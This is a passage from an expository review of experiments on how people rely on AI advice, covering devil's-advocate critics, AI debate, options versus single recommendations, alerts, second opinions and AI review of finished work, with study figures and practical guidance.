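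Where the AI has to see the doctor's reasoning, Lopez and colleagues found two partial safeguards. The first was telling the AI that the clinician was not confident. In the three models they tested this on, it recovered the correct diagnoses lost to flawed input and kept the benefit of good input. The second was running each case 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged across all the models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps. For models that readily conform, they recommend asking for the AI's list before entering any human reasoning.

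Hiding the doctor's answer from the AI won't prevent mistakes that both would make independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that one source of these mistakes is that a model trained largely on human medical writing may absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians.

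## Using the AI as a critic or devil's advocate

If AI models tend to agree with the people who consult them, one remedy is to instruct an AI to disagree. Such a critic can make people reconsider an answer they would otherwise have accepted, but it can also persuade them to abandon a correct one. Which happens more often depends on what the critic argues against and how often that is wrong.

### Three things an AI can argue against

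Suppose a doctor leans towards "no clot" on a chest scan, and an AI advisor also reports "no clot". A critic could challenge the AI's recommendation, the doctor's choice or the doctor's reasoning.

| Target | How criticism could reduce blind acceptance | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's recommendation | The doctor hears why the advice may be wrong before accepting it | The doctor discards good advice |
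| The person's or group's favoured choice | The doctor reconsiders a mistake that the AI shares | The doctor abandons a correct diagnosis |
| The person's reasoning | The doctor notices a neglected finding and has better grounds for judging the AI's answer | The doctor starts to doubt sound reasoning, or the AI's help in general |

An objection that comes every time carries no information in itself. If the doctor is right 80% of the time and the critic always objects, the doctor is still 80% likely to be right after the objection. Only the content of the argument can help. Suppose instead that the AI judges the scan independently, is also right 80% of the time, and objects only when it disagrees. If their errors are independent, it objects in 32% of cases and the doctor is right in only half of those, so the objection deserves attention even before the doctor has read the argument.

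### Objecting to whatever the person chose

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three AI roles in an experiment with 140 people, who sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's help and could revise their answer. The Recommender gave the AI's answer and highlighted the words for and against it. The Analyzer showed evidence for and against every category without recommending one. The Devil's Advocate highlighted only the words that counted against the person's answer and suggested an alternative, even when the AI agreed with the person. The AI was right on either 90% or 65% of the items, and participants knew its accuracy.

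When the AI was 90% accurate, people were more accurate with the Recommender than with the Devil's Advocate (*p* < 0.05), and they underrelied on the Devil's Advocate more (*p* < 0.001). They overrelied on the Devil's Advocate less than on the Analyzer, but the experiment found no clear difference in overreliance between the Devil's Advocate and the Recommender. The AI was wrong on only two of the 20 news items, so the overreliance result depends on those two items.

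With the 65% AI, the Devil's Advocate lowered overreliance compared with the Recommender (*p* < 0.05) but raised underreliance. It also left people less accurate than the Analyzer did (*p* < 0.001). Participants were right about 80% of the time before any help, so roughly four in five objections attacked a correct answer. (Ma and colleagues count any wrong final answer as overreliance if the AI was also wrong, even if the two answers differed.)

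People found the Devil's Advocate more mentally demanding than the Analyzer when the AI was 90% accurate, and they were reluctant to keep using it at either accuracy level.

### Objecting to the AI's recommendation

Groups may need a critic more than individuals do, since members can follow each other as well as the AI. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested four GPT-3.5 critics with 350 people in 120 small groups. Each member saw an AI's recommendation and predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The group then discussed the case, and the majority's final prediction counted. Each critic argued against either the AI's recommendation or the group's initial majority, and either posted three short critiques at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

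The researchers deliberately trained the AI on incomplete data, and it was right in only about 56% of cases. Nearly half of the objections to it were therefore justified, so these were close to the best possible conditions for a devil's advocate that always objects.

Only the interactive critic of the AI improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, 0.135 standard deviations compared with groups that had no critic (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269). If answers are scored as right or wrong, that is probably a gain of no more than 7 percentage points. Because four critics were tested, a result this close to the significance threshold (*p* = 0.047) could be due to chance.

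No critic significantly changed overreliance. Underreliance, or rejecting correct recommendations, may have fallen slightly when the critic posted its objections to the AI only at the start (*p* = 0.062), perhaps because weak objections reassured the groups. Critics that argued against the majority had no clear effect on accuracy or reliance.

Reported workload hardly changed, although groups with an interactive critic that challenged the AI wrote about 200 more words per discussion log. These groups were the most accurate, yet they rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful. Some participants mocked or ignored repetitive critics.

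The improvement came mainly from the kinds of cases included in the AI's training data. That data left out Black defendants with few previous offences, and the AI was right about only 37.5% of those the groups judged. The critic did not reliably reduce overreliance in these cases, where groups needed it most. The critic had the AI's recommendation but no information about what the training data lacked. A critic with that information might have raised better objections, but Chiang and colleagues did not test one.

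### Objecting only when trust is high

In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason tested objections that appear only when a person seems to trust the AI too much. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases. On each problem, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

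Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. When the AI disagreed with them, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, while those with lower trust accepted 8%. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, while the other doctors rejected 40%.

When trust was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why its own recommendation might be wrong. At those moments, overreliance fell by 10% to 23% across the three set-ups, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. The sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates also fell, so the improvement was not cancelled out by people rejecting more correct advice. Showing the counter-arguments on every problem helped less. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-arguments than when they never did.

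When trust was low (below 5), the opposite treatment, an explanation supporting the AI's recommendation, reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% and raised accuracy by 10% to 19%. But always showing this explanation lowered the doctors' accuracy.

A further test used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to help laypeople with the science questions. It combined both treatments:

| When the person and AI first disagreed | Plain recommendation | Adapted to trust |
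|---|---|---|
| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These effects are large, but each condition had only 20 or 30 participants. A plain ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced errors, so some of the benefit may come from slowing people down, regardless of the objection's content. The experiments did not report how much effort the arguments required.

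The method would also be hard to use at work. Most employees don't learn the right answer after each decision, and few would rate their trust dozens of times a day. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from earlier interactions, and none reliably detected moments of high or low trust. High trust can also be justified. If the AI is far more accurate than the person, an objection at that moment may do harm.

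### Questioning the person's reasoning

A critic can also examine how someone reached an answer. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) built such a critic for people predicting whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price. Each person chose a price band and selected the features that supported it, such as living area or kitchen quality.

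The AI then calculated how its confidence in that band would change if the person added or dropped a feature. If the change was large enough, it asked the person to estimate the effect, gave its own estimate and showed what had happened to similar houses in its training data. It could also point to features that supported a different price band, but it never revealed its own prediction.

The experiment had 402 participants, including 104 who used the critic and 97 who saw ordinary recommendations with explanations. The AI was right on 80% of the assisted cases. Overreliance was 54.3% with the critic and 67.0% with recommendations, while underreliance was 28.1% with the critic and 20.2% with recommendations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

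The formula used earlier for judging first shows why less overreliance did not produce better decisions. The critic lowered overreliance by 12.7 points and raised underreliance by 7.9. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the expected change in accuracy is

(0.20 × 12.7) − (0.80 × 7.9) ≈ −3.8 points.

That assumes everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one, so the true loss of accuracy could be higher. At these rates, a critic improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 62% of the time.

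Some of the fall in overreliance may have come from hiding the AI's answer. A third group also never saw the AI's answer, only evidence for and against each price band. When their first choice differed from the AI's, people in that group ended up choosing the AI's answer 39% of the time, compared with 24% for people who used the critic. The critique therefore seems to have had an additional effect, though it kept people from choosing right answers as well as wrong ones.

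Participants rated the critic's mental demand at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for recommendations. Of the 102 who gave a usable answer, 75 would have preferred to see the AI's prediction, and some complained of too much information or said they had begun to doubt themselves. The critic clearly reduced overreliance only among people who knew something about the property market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. Tian and colleagues split the sample in several ways, so these subgroup results need confirming. The results do fit the idea that people need some knowledge to use criticism.

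The next table compares each critic with a plain AI recommendation.

| Critic | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, AI right 90% of the time | No clear difference | Higher | Lower | Higher than with the Analyzer |
| Ma and colleagues, AI right 65% of the time | Lower | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Chiang and colleagues, interactive critic of the AI | No clear difference | No clear difference | Higher | Similar workload, longer discussions |
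| Tian and colleagues | Lower | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| *Adjust for Trust*, objections at high trust | Lower | No offsetting rise | Higher | Not reported |

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Organisations used devil's advocates long before AI. Research on human groups found that assigning someone the role can lead to more thorough discussion and better decisions than letting everyone agree. But Chiang and colleagues, summarising that research, note that dissent is most powerful when the dissenters believe what they say. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of three versions of an assigned devil's advocate.

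One reason to use an AI as devil's advocate is that people struggle to argue for a view they don't hold, as *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes, and their objections can be superficial. The role can also make them worry about being accepted by the group. An AI has no standing in the group to lose, and it can argue fluently for either side. But colleagues who know that the AI must object have reason to discount its objections, just as they would if a person were playing the part. A sincere dissenter's objection, by contrast, is evidence that somebody has looked at the case and reached a different answer.

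*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could make dissent easier. The 96 participants worked in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. When the AI regularly posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and people's satisfaction improved. In another arrangement, juniors could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded and posted them as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

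Lee and colleagues measured how participants felt about the discussions but not whether their decisions were right. Participants welcomed the AI's dissent, but the experiment cannot show that it improved their decisions. A junior participant in a related study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), explained the appeal, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." That paper also hypothesizes that too much challenge could overload a group and make its decisions worse.

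### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

A single critic gives people only one side of the argument. In a debate, a separate AI argues for each answer and a person judges between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim for three rounds and answered the person's questions. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debate sessions, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% in the single-copy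 sessions. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average, which is too long for routine decisions.

The sessions with a single advocate also show what happens when an AI opposes a person regardless of the truth. In 223 of them, it happened to argue against the person's first answer:

| Person's first answer | Sessions | Right after hearing the opposing case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | 140 | 49.3% |

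The advocate corrected about three quarters of the wrong answers but talked people out of half of the right ones. Because more people had started out right than wrong, accuracy across these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single advocate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Their five experiments had 507 participants, who chose between a true and a false statement. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while a single advocate left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But the debate group started below the 50%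 expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return to normal after an unlucky start.

Combining several people's votes after a debate, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When groups talked after the debate, their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). As with the hybrid confirmation tree, keeping judgments separate and combining them by a rule worked at least as well as discussion.

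Neither experiment compared debate with a good advisor. The single advocate argued for a wrong answer half the time, which no organisation would accept from an advisor. In Carro and colleagues' data, AI models that answered the same questions without a debate were right about 80% of the time, far more often than people who had read a debate. Someone who can rely on an AI to give its best answer would do better to accept that answer. Debate is more useful when people can't safely rely on the AI to do so, for instance because it might have a reason to mislead them.

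### Choosing between a permanent, conditional or absent objector

An AI that always objects makes sense when the answer it criticizes is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. At the rates Tian and colleagues found, a critic of decisions made with a 90% accurate AI would be worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance did at least 5.6 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. The decision must also be important enough to justify the extra time. Such a critic might suit a committee that approves a few very large loans a year, especially if its junior members rarely contradict the chair. Even then, having one AI argue for the loan and another against it is probably safer than having only the critic.

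For most other work, it is better for the AI to object only under certain conditions. The simplest condition is real disagreement, where the AI judges the case without seeing the person's answer and objects only if its own answer differs, as it would when giving a second opinion or flagging errors in finished work. It could also object when confidence in its recommendation is low, when the case is unlike those in its training data, or when the user accepts almost everything. The experiments support making objections conditional on trust, but nobody has compared these conditions on the same task. An organisation would have to test them on its own past cases, including cases where the AI was right.

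A system should not include a devil's advocate against the AI's advice when the AI is clearly more accurate than its users and they already reject too much of that advice, as people often did in the datasets used to test the hybrid confirmation tree. Giving users more reasons to doubt the AI would probably lead them to reject even more of its advice.

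## Giving options, evidence or a second source instead of one recommendation

An AI doesn't have to argue against a doctor to make the doctor think. It can also give less of an answer and leave more of the work to the person. For a suspected clot, the choices look like this:

| What the AI gives | Example | What the doctor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | "Clot" | Accept or reject it |
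| Options to consider | "Clot or pneumonia" | Choose between them |
| Options to avoid | "Do not send the patient home" | Find the best of the remaining plans |
| Evidence | Findings for and against each diagnosis | Weigh the findings |
| An alert | "Look at this scan again" | Work out what is wrong |
| An answer on request | Nothing until the doctor asks | Decide whether to ask |
| A second source | "Clot", next to a colleague's "no clot" | Decide which to believe |

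In several experiments, people who had to do more of the work accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but they often rejected more of its right answers too. In a study of intensive-care doctors, the plainest form of advice worked best.

### One treatment, several options or a list to avoid

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that compares a patient with 100 similar past patients. It ranks 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment by the death rate among those patients who received each one.

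The researchers first checked the AI against the records of 6,928 patients. Its choices were estimated to be better overall than the treatments doctors had given, based on survival and changes in severity. That advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and among those whose plausible treatments differed widely. Doctors are likely to want advice most in such cases, so the team used complex cases for its experiment.

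In the experiment, 228 US critical care physicians chose treatments for four to six patients each. Depending on the group, the AI showed them one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without the AI. Five specialists had already rated the 14 to 16 possible plans for each case, and a decision counted as optimal if the chosen plan had the highest rating.

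| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians made significantly better decisions when given a single recommendation than when given options to avoid. No form of advice differed significantly from no advice, though the single recommendation came close (*p* = 0.077). In a supplementary analysis that accepted any "good enough" plan and adjusted for the quality of the advice, the single recommendation significantly improved decisions.

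Physicians did surprisingly well with the AI's recommendation, given that the recommended treatment was optimal only about a third of the time. To find out why, the researchers placed the plans on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They called a plan adjacent if it was one step from a plan the AI had named, such as the same fluids with one vasopressor instead of none. The table shows how often physicians chose each kind of plan, first without the AI and then with it.

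| Advice | Plans the AI named | Adjacent plans the AI did not name |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment, all cases | 8.0% → 26.8% | 33.3% → 33.2% |
| Recommended treatment, good advice | – | 48.7% → 21.3% |
| Recommended treatment, poor advice | – | 25.5% → 38.8% |
| Options to consider, good advice | 29.7% → 57.2% | 52.3% → 34.1% |
| Options to consider, poor advice | 1.8% → 17.8% | 42.1% → 38.2% |
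| Options to avoid, good advice | 5.2% → 5.0% | 47.0% → 41.2% |
| Options to avoid, poor advice | 15.5% → 4.1% | 69.1% → 71.0% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation moved towards it by a similar amount whether it was good or poor, which suggests some overreliance. But they treated adjacent plans differently. When the recommendation was good, they chose adjacent plans less often. When it was poor, they seemed to choose them more often, and those plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. (The increase from 25.5% to 38.8% could be due to chance, but the difference between the responses to good and poor advice was highly significant.)

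Some physicians moved to plans that the AI could not recommend. For a woman with a kidney infection, the share of physicians who chose to start a vasopressor only if fluids failed rose by 24 percentage points, although the AI's 12 treatments included no such conditional plan. Counting only accepted and rejected recommendations would record these decisions as rejections and miss the AI's influence.

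The other formats did not produce this helpful adjustment. When the AI listed options, physicians chose the listed plans more often, whether those plans were good or poor, and poor advice did not increase their use of adjacent plans. Warnings about poor plans changed little because physicians rarely chose those plans anyway, but many physicians dropped a good plan when the AI warned against it.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation is easy to understand, which leaves physicians more attention for the patient. Seven physicians wrote that the AI made them think harder about a case or reassess it, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One physician complained, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." In the options-to-avoid group, 23 physicians said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

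With only six cases, the difference between good and poor advice could partly reflect differences between patients. The researchers also added the analysis of adjacent plans after collecting their data. Adjusting a poor recommendation helps only if the right answer is nearby, so the result is more relevant to doses, prices and plans than to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has a clot, where an answer can't be partly right.

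### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against hypotheses instead of recommending one. He argued that explaining a recommendation only justifies an answer the machine has already chosen, leaving the person to accept or reject it. People who make difficult decisions normally form several hypotheses and test them, so Miller wanted AI to support that process.

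A doctor who suspects a clot, for example, could ask the AI for the findings for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for pneumonia. Unlike a devil's advocate, the AI gives both sides, and the doctor chooses which hypotheses to examine, including ones the AI considers unlikely.

Miller, Thao Le and colleagues tested giving people evidence without a recommendation in 2024. They reported that it made decisions more accurate and reduced overreliance compared with giving recommendations, but slightly increased underreliance. Ma and colleagues also tested this approach in their news-sorting experiment, with mixed results compared with a devil's advocate.

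An AI still influences people when its recommendation is hidden, because it selects and weighs the evidence they see. People can often work out which answer the evidence favours, as some probably did in the house-price experiment by Tian and colleagues. If the model's analysis of the case is wrong, its evidence can be as misleading as its recommendation.

### Alerts, warnings and unfinished answers

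An alert leaves even more to the person because it only signals that a decision needs attention. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared alerts with full recommendations among about 300 chess players from 55 countries. At some critical moments, the AI either showed players the best move or told them only that the moment was important. In other games, players had no help.

Both kinds of help improved performance. Players chose better moves at the critical moment if the AI revealed the answer, but played worse once they were on their own again. After an alert, they improved less at first but played better in the moves that followed. An alert alone gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of a full recommendation, but gave weaker players less. Because the chess AI was almost always right, the experiment shows that following good advice can make later play worse, but not whether alerts protect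 people from bad advice.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three smaller changes to a language model's advice. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. One group saw the plain advice, and the other three saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the reasoning intact but the final answer left for them to work out.

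The table shows results for the logic questions, where the researchers made half of the advice wrong. It covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left implicit | 37% | 42% |

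Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance. Underreliance appeared to rise with both, but those increases could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between accepting right and wrong advice (*p* = 0.04). None of the changes significantly improved accuracy.

In the bean-jar task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve that ratio, and leaving the answer implicit had a clearer downside. If any movement towards the AI's estimate counts as reliance, overreliance fell from 85% to 57% with the implicit answer, but underreliance rose from 9% to 33%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the first estimate. Some probably decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

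A disclaimer is easy to add, but this is weak evidence for relying on one. The benefit appeared on one of two tasks, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears with every answer, as staff do with constant alarms.

### A second source next to the AI's advice

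Showing another person's answer next to the AI's gives people a reason to question the AI when the two disagree, but the other person's answer can also be wrong. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* with online workers who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Participants saw the AI's answer from the start, and the AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first two experiments, most participants also saw a second opinion on every review.

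The first experiment, with 428 people, used real answers from other workers, chosen because they had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. All three kinds of second opinion lowered overreliance and raised underreliance, and none significantly changed accuracy. When the second opinions came from the workers who agreed with the AI most often, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6.

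The formula used for judging first shows why those changes did not help. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the expected change in accuracy is

(0.25 × 12) − (0.75 × 6.1) ≈ −1.6 points.

At those rates, the second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time. This was because people relied less on the AI whenever the second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. They did not rely on it more when the two agreed.

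Some of the second opinions were also poor. The workers who agreed with the AI least disagreed with it on 14 of the 20 reviews. The AI was wrong on only 5, so these workers must have been wrong on at least 9 and right at most 55% of the time, but participants had no record of the workers' accuracy.

The second experiment, with 516 people, attributed the same opinions either to another worker or to a second AI. Which source was named made no significant difference. In two of the four arrangements, people were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the first AI's answer. Since the second AI's answers came from people, this experiment shows how people react to the label. An actual second AI would probably share more of the first one's mistakes than people do.

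In the third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw the second opinion only if they clicked a button, and just over a third ever did. Among everyone who had the button, underreliance still rose, but overreliance did not change significantly.

The results looked better for 31 people who had asked for a second opinion at least once and got it from workers who usually agreed with the AI. Their overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among matched participants who had no button for requesting second opinions, and their underreliance was not significantly higher. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, which could be due to chance. When the second opinions came from workers who often disagreed with the AI, underreliance rose even among people who had asked for them.

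That is a small comparison, made after the main results were known, and people who ask for another opinion may be more careful in ways that a survey doesn't capture. In the group with workers who usually agreed, those who used the button were also only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong (51% of those reviews) than when it was right (47%). An organisation that offers an optional second opinion should therefore check when its staff ask for one. It could also send some disagreements to an independent tiebreaker, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the first person's ability to judge two advisors.

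### Advice on request and the loss of "I don't know"

An organisation might also make the AI's answer optional, hoping that people will ask for it only when they need it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on access to AI, with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

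This table shows how often people declined when no money was at stake.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | On request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% |

Requiring people to ask for advice offered almost no protection, because they nearly always asked. In experiments 2 and 3, people with no money at stake asked for it on more than five of the six questions. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rating rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

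Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In experiment 3, which repeated these terms with every question, people with access to AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%. They also asked for advice less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same terms. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but none of their experiments showed this.

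Because the AI was almost always wrong, the experiments cannot show whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when it is usually right, in which case answering more questions would often be sensible. Questions about films are also unlike decisions that could harm someone. But the experiments recorded how often people said they didn't know, which the usual measures of reliance leave out. A doctor who is unsure can order another test or call a colleague, and a study that forces everyone to choose an answer cannot detect whether AI makes doctors do this less often.

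Other studies also suggest that people sometimes ask for advice when it won't help. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people could consult ChatGPT while answering reasoning and knowledge questions, and more than half did. In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People may have asked mainly when they had no answer of their own, which would make them more likely to accept whatever it told them.

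On-demand AI help may also reduce learning. INSEAD Knowledge reports that chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less than half as much as those whose help the system regulated. The students with on-demand help knew they were relying on it too much but kept increasing their use.

A practical response is to make "unsure" a normal answer on the form, with a clear next step such as referral to a colleague, and to track how often people choose it before and after the AI is introduced. The AI could also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test such an AI, so it is unclear how much seeing it decline would encourage people to admit their own uncertainty.

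### Choosing the form of help for each case

The chess results suggest that the best form of help may vary between people and between cases. One way to choose it is to write a rule in advance. *Adjust for Trust*, for example, gave supporting explanations when trust was low and counter-arguments when it was high. Another way is to have a program learn the rule from earlier decisions.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) took the second approach. It used reinforcement learning, a method for finding which actions lead to the best results over time, to choose which form of help to give. The program learns "offline", from records of past decisions instead of experiments on new users. The aim can be to reach accurate decisions or to help people learn the task.

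*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the manuscript, attributes overreliance to people engaging only superficially with what the AI provides. The forms of help therefore include an explanation without a recommendation, because people who have to draw the conclusion themselves may think harder, reject more wrong answers and learn more.

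Harvard's engineering school describes two experiments from this work, which Buçinca and Krzysztof Gajos published in 2026. In both, people given help chosen to maximise accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than people who always got the AI's answer. In many cases, they also outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, which few combinations of people and AI achieve.

That makes adaptive help one of the more promising alternatives to a fixed recommendation, but it is harder to set up. The program needs records of how people decided with each form of help, and the correct answers. It may also have to relearn its rule when the AI or the staff change. An organisation without such records could start with a plain recommendation and vary the form of help on a random sample of cases.

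## Using the AI to check finished human work

In the reviewer role, people see the AI's output only when it finds a possible error in work they have already done, whereas most of the arrangements so far give them some AI help on every case. For example, a doctor reads a scan and writes a report without help. The AI then compares the report with the scan and scores how likely the report is to contain an error. Only if the score is above a threshold does the doctor see a flag, such as "possible clot in the left lung, not mentioned", and either revise the report or dismiss the flag. Radiologists call an AI used in this way a second reader. Unlike a devil's advocate's objection, a flag is some evidence of an error, and the strength of that evidence depends on the threshold.

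### What the threshold does to the flags

A low threshold catches more errors than a high one but also raises more false alarms. Suppose that at a low threshold the AI flags 90% of the reports that contain an error and 10% of those that don't. At a high threshold, it flags 60% and 1%, respectively. The table shows what happens to 1,000 reports.

| Reports with an error | Threshold | Errors flagged | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
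|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Low | 18 | 2 | 98 | 16% |
| 20 | High | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% |
| 200 | Low | 180 | 20 | 80 | 69% |
| 200 | High | 120 | 80 | 8 | 94% |

If *e* is the share of reports with an error, *d* the share of those that the AI flags and *g* the share of correct reports that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

*ed* ÷ [*ed* + (1 − *e*)*g*].

When errors are rare, even a small *g* produces more false alarms than real catches, because there are so many correct reports to flag by mistake. The same AI therefore seems less reliable to a careful team than to a careless one.

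Out of 20 errors, the low threshold catches six more than the high one and adds 88 false alarms. If each false alarm takes two minutes to dismiss, each extra error caught takes about half an hour of work, which is little time for a missed clot but a lot for a spelling mistake. This calculation assumes that doctors read every flag properly. If so many false alarms led them to dismiss half of the correct flags, they would fix only nine errors at the low threshold, fewer than the 12 they could fix at the high one.

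### Flags that appear only on disagreement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a simple version of the reviewer role. People recruited online judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 86 people judged some pairs without AI, some with the AI's answer shown from the start, and some where they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed, in which case they could change theirs.

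The published percentages imply these results for every 1,000 pairs in the last condition:

| | AI right (925) | AI wrong (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Person agreed with the AI, so no flag appeared | 827 | 19 |
| Flag appeared and the person switched | 58 | 9 |
| Flag appeared and the person kept their answer | 40 | 47 |

About 88% of people's first answers and 93.2% of their final answers were correct. The flags led people to correct 58 errors and make nine new ones. People followed 59% of the correct flags and 16% of the wrong ones. This gives a discrimination score, *d′*, of about 1.2, compared with 0.43 in Berger and colleagues' data.

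Final accuracy did not differ significantly between using flags and showing the AI's answer from the start. Whether overreliance fell depends on whether it includes AI errors that people had also made on their own. With the AI's answer visible from the start, people ended up agreeing with 28% of its errors. With flags, they switched to the AI's wrong answer in only 12% of cases, but in another 26% they had already made the same error, so no flag appeared, bringing the total to 38%. Underreliance was slightly lower with flags, at about 4% compared with 6%. These figures rest on only nine face pairs that the AI got wrong.

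Two other experiments let people request information from the AI. In the first, 80 people requested the AI's answer on 27% of face pairs. They followed it more often when they had asked for it than when it was there from the start. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed corrections they needed. In the second, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could also ask for its rating of how similar the two faces were. They asked on 13% of pairs, apparently when they doubted the AI, and then followed it less, even when it was right. Neither arrangement significantly changed overall accuracy. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then reject more correct advice or never see it.

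### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

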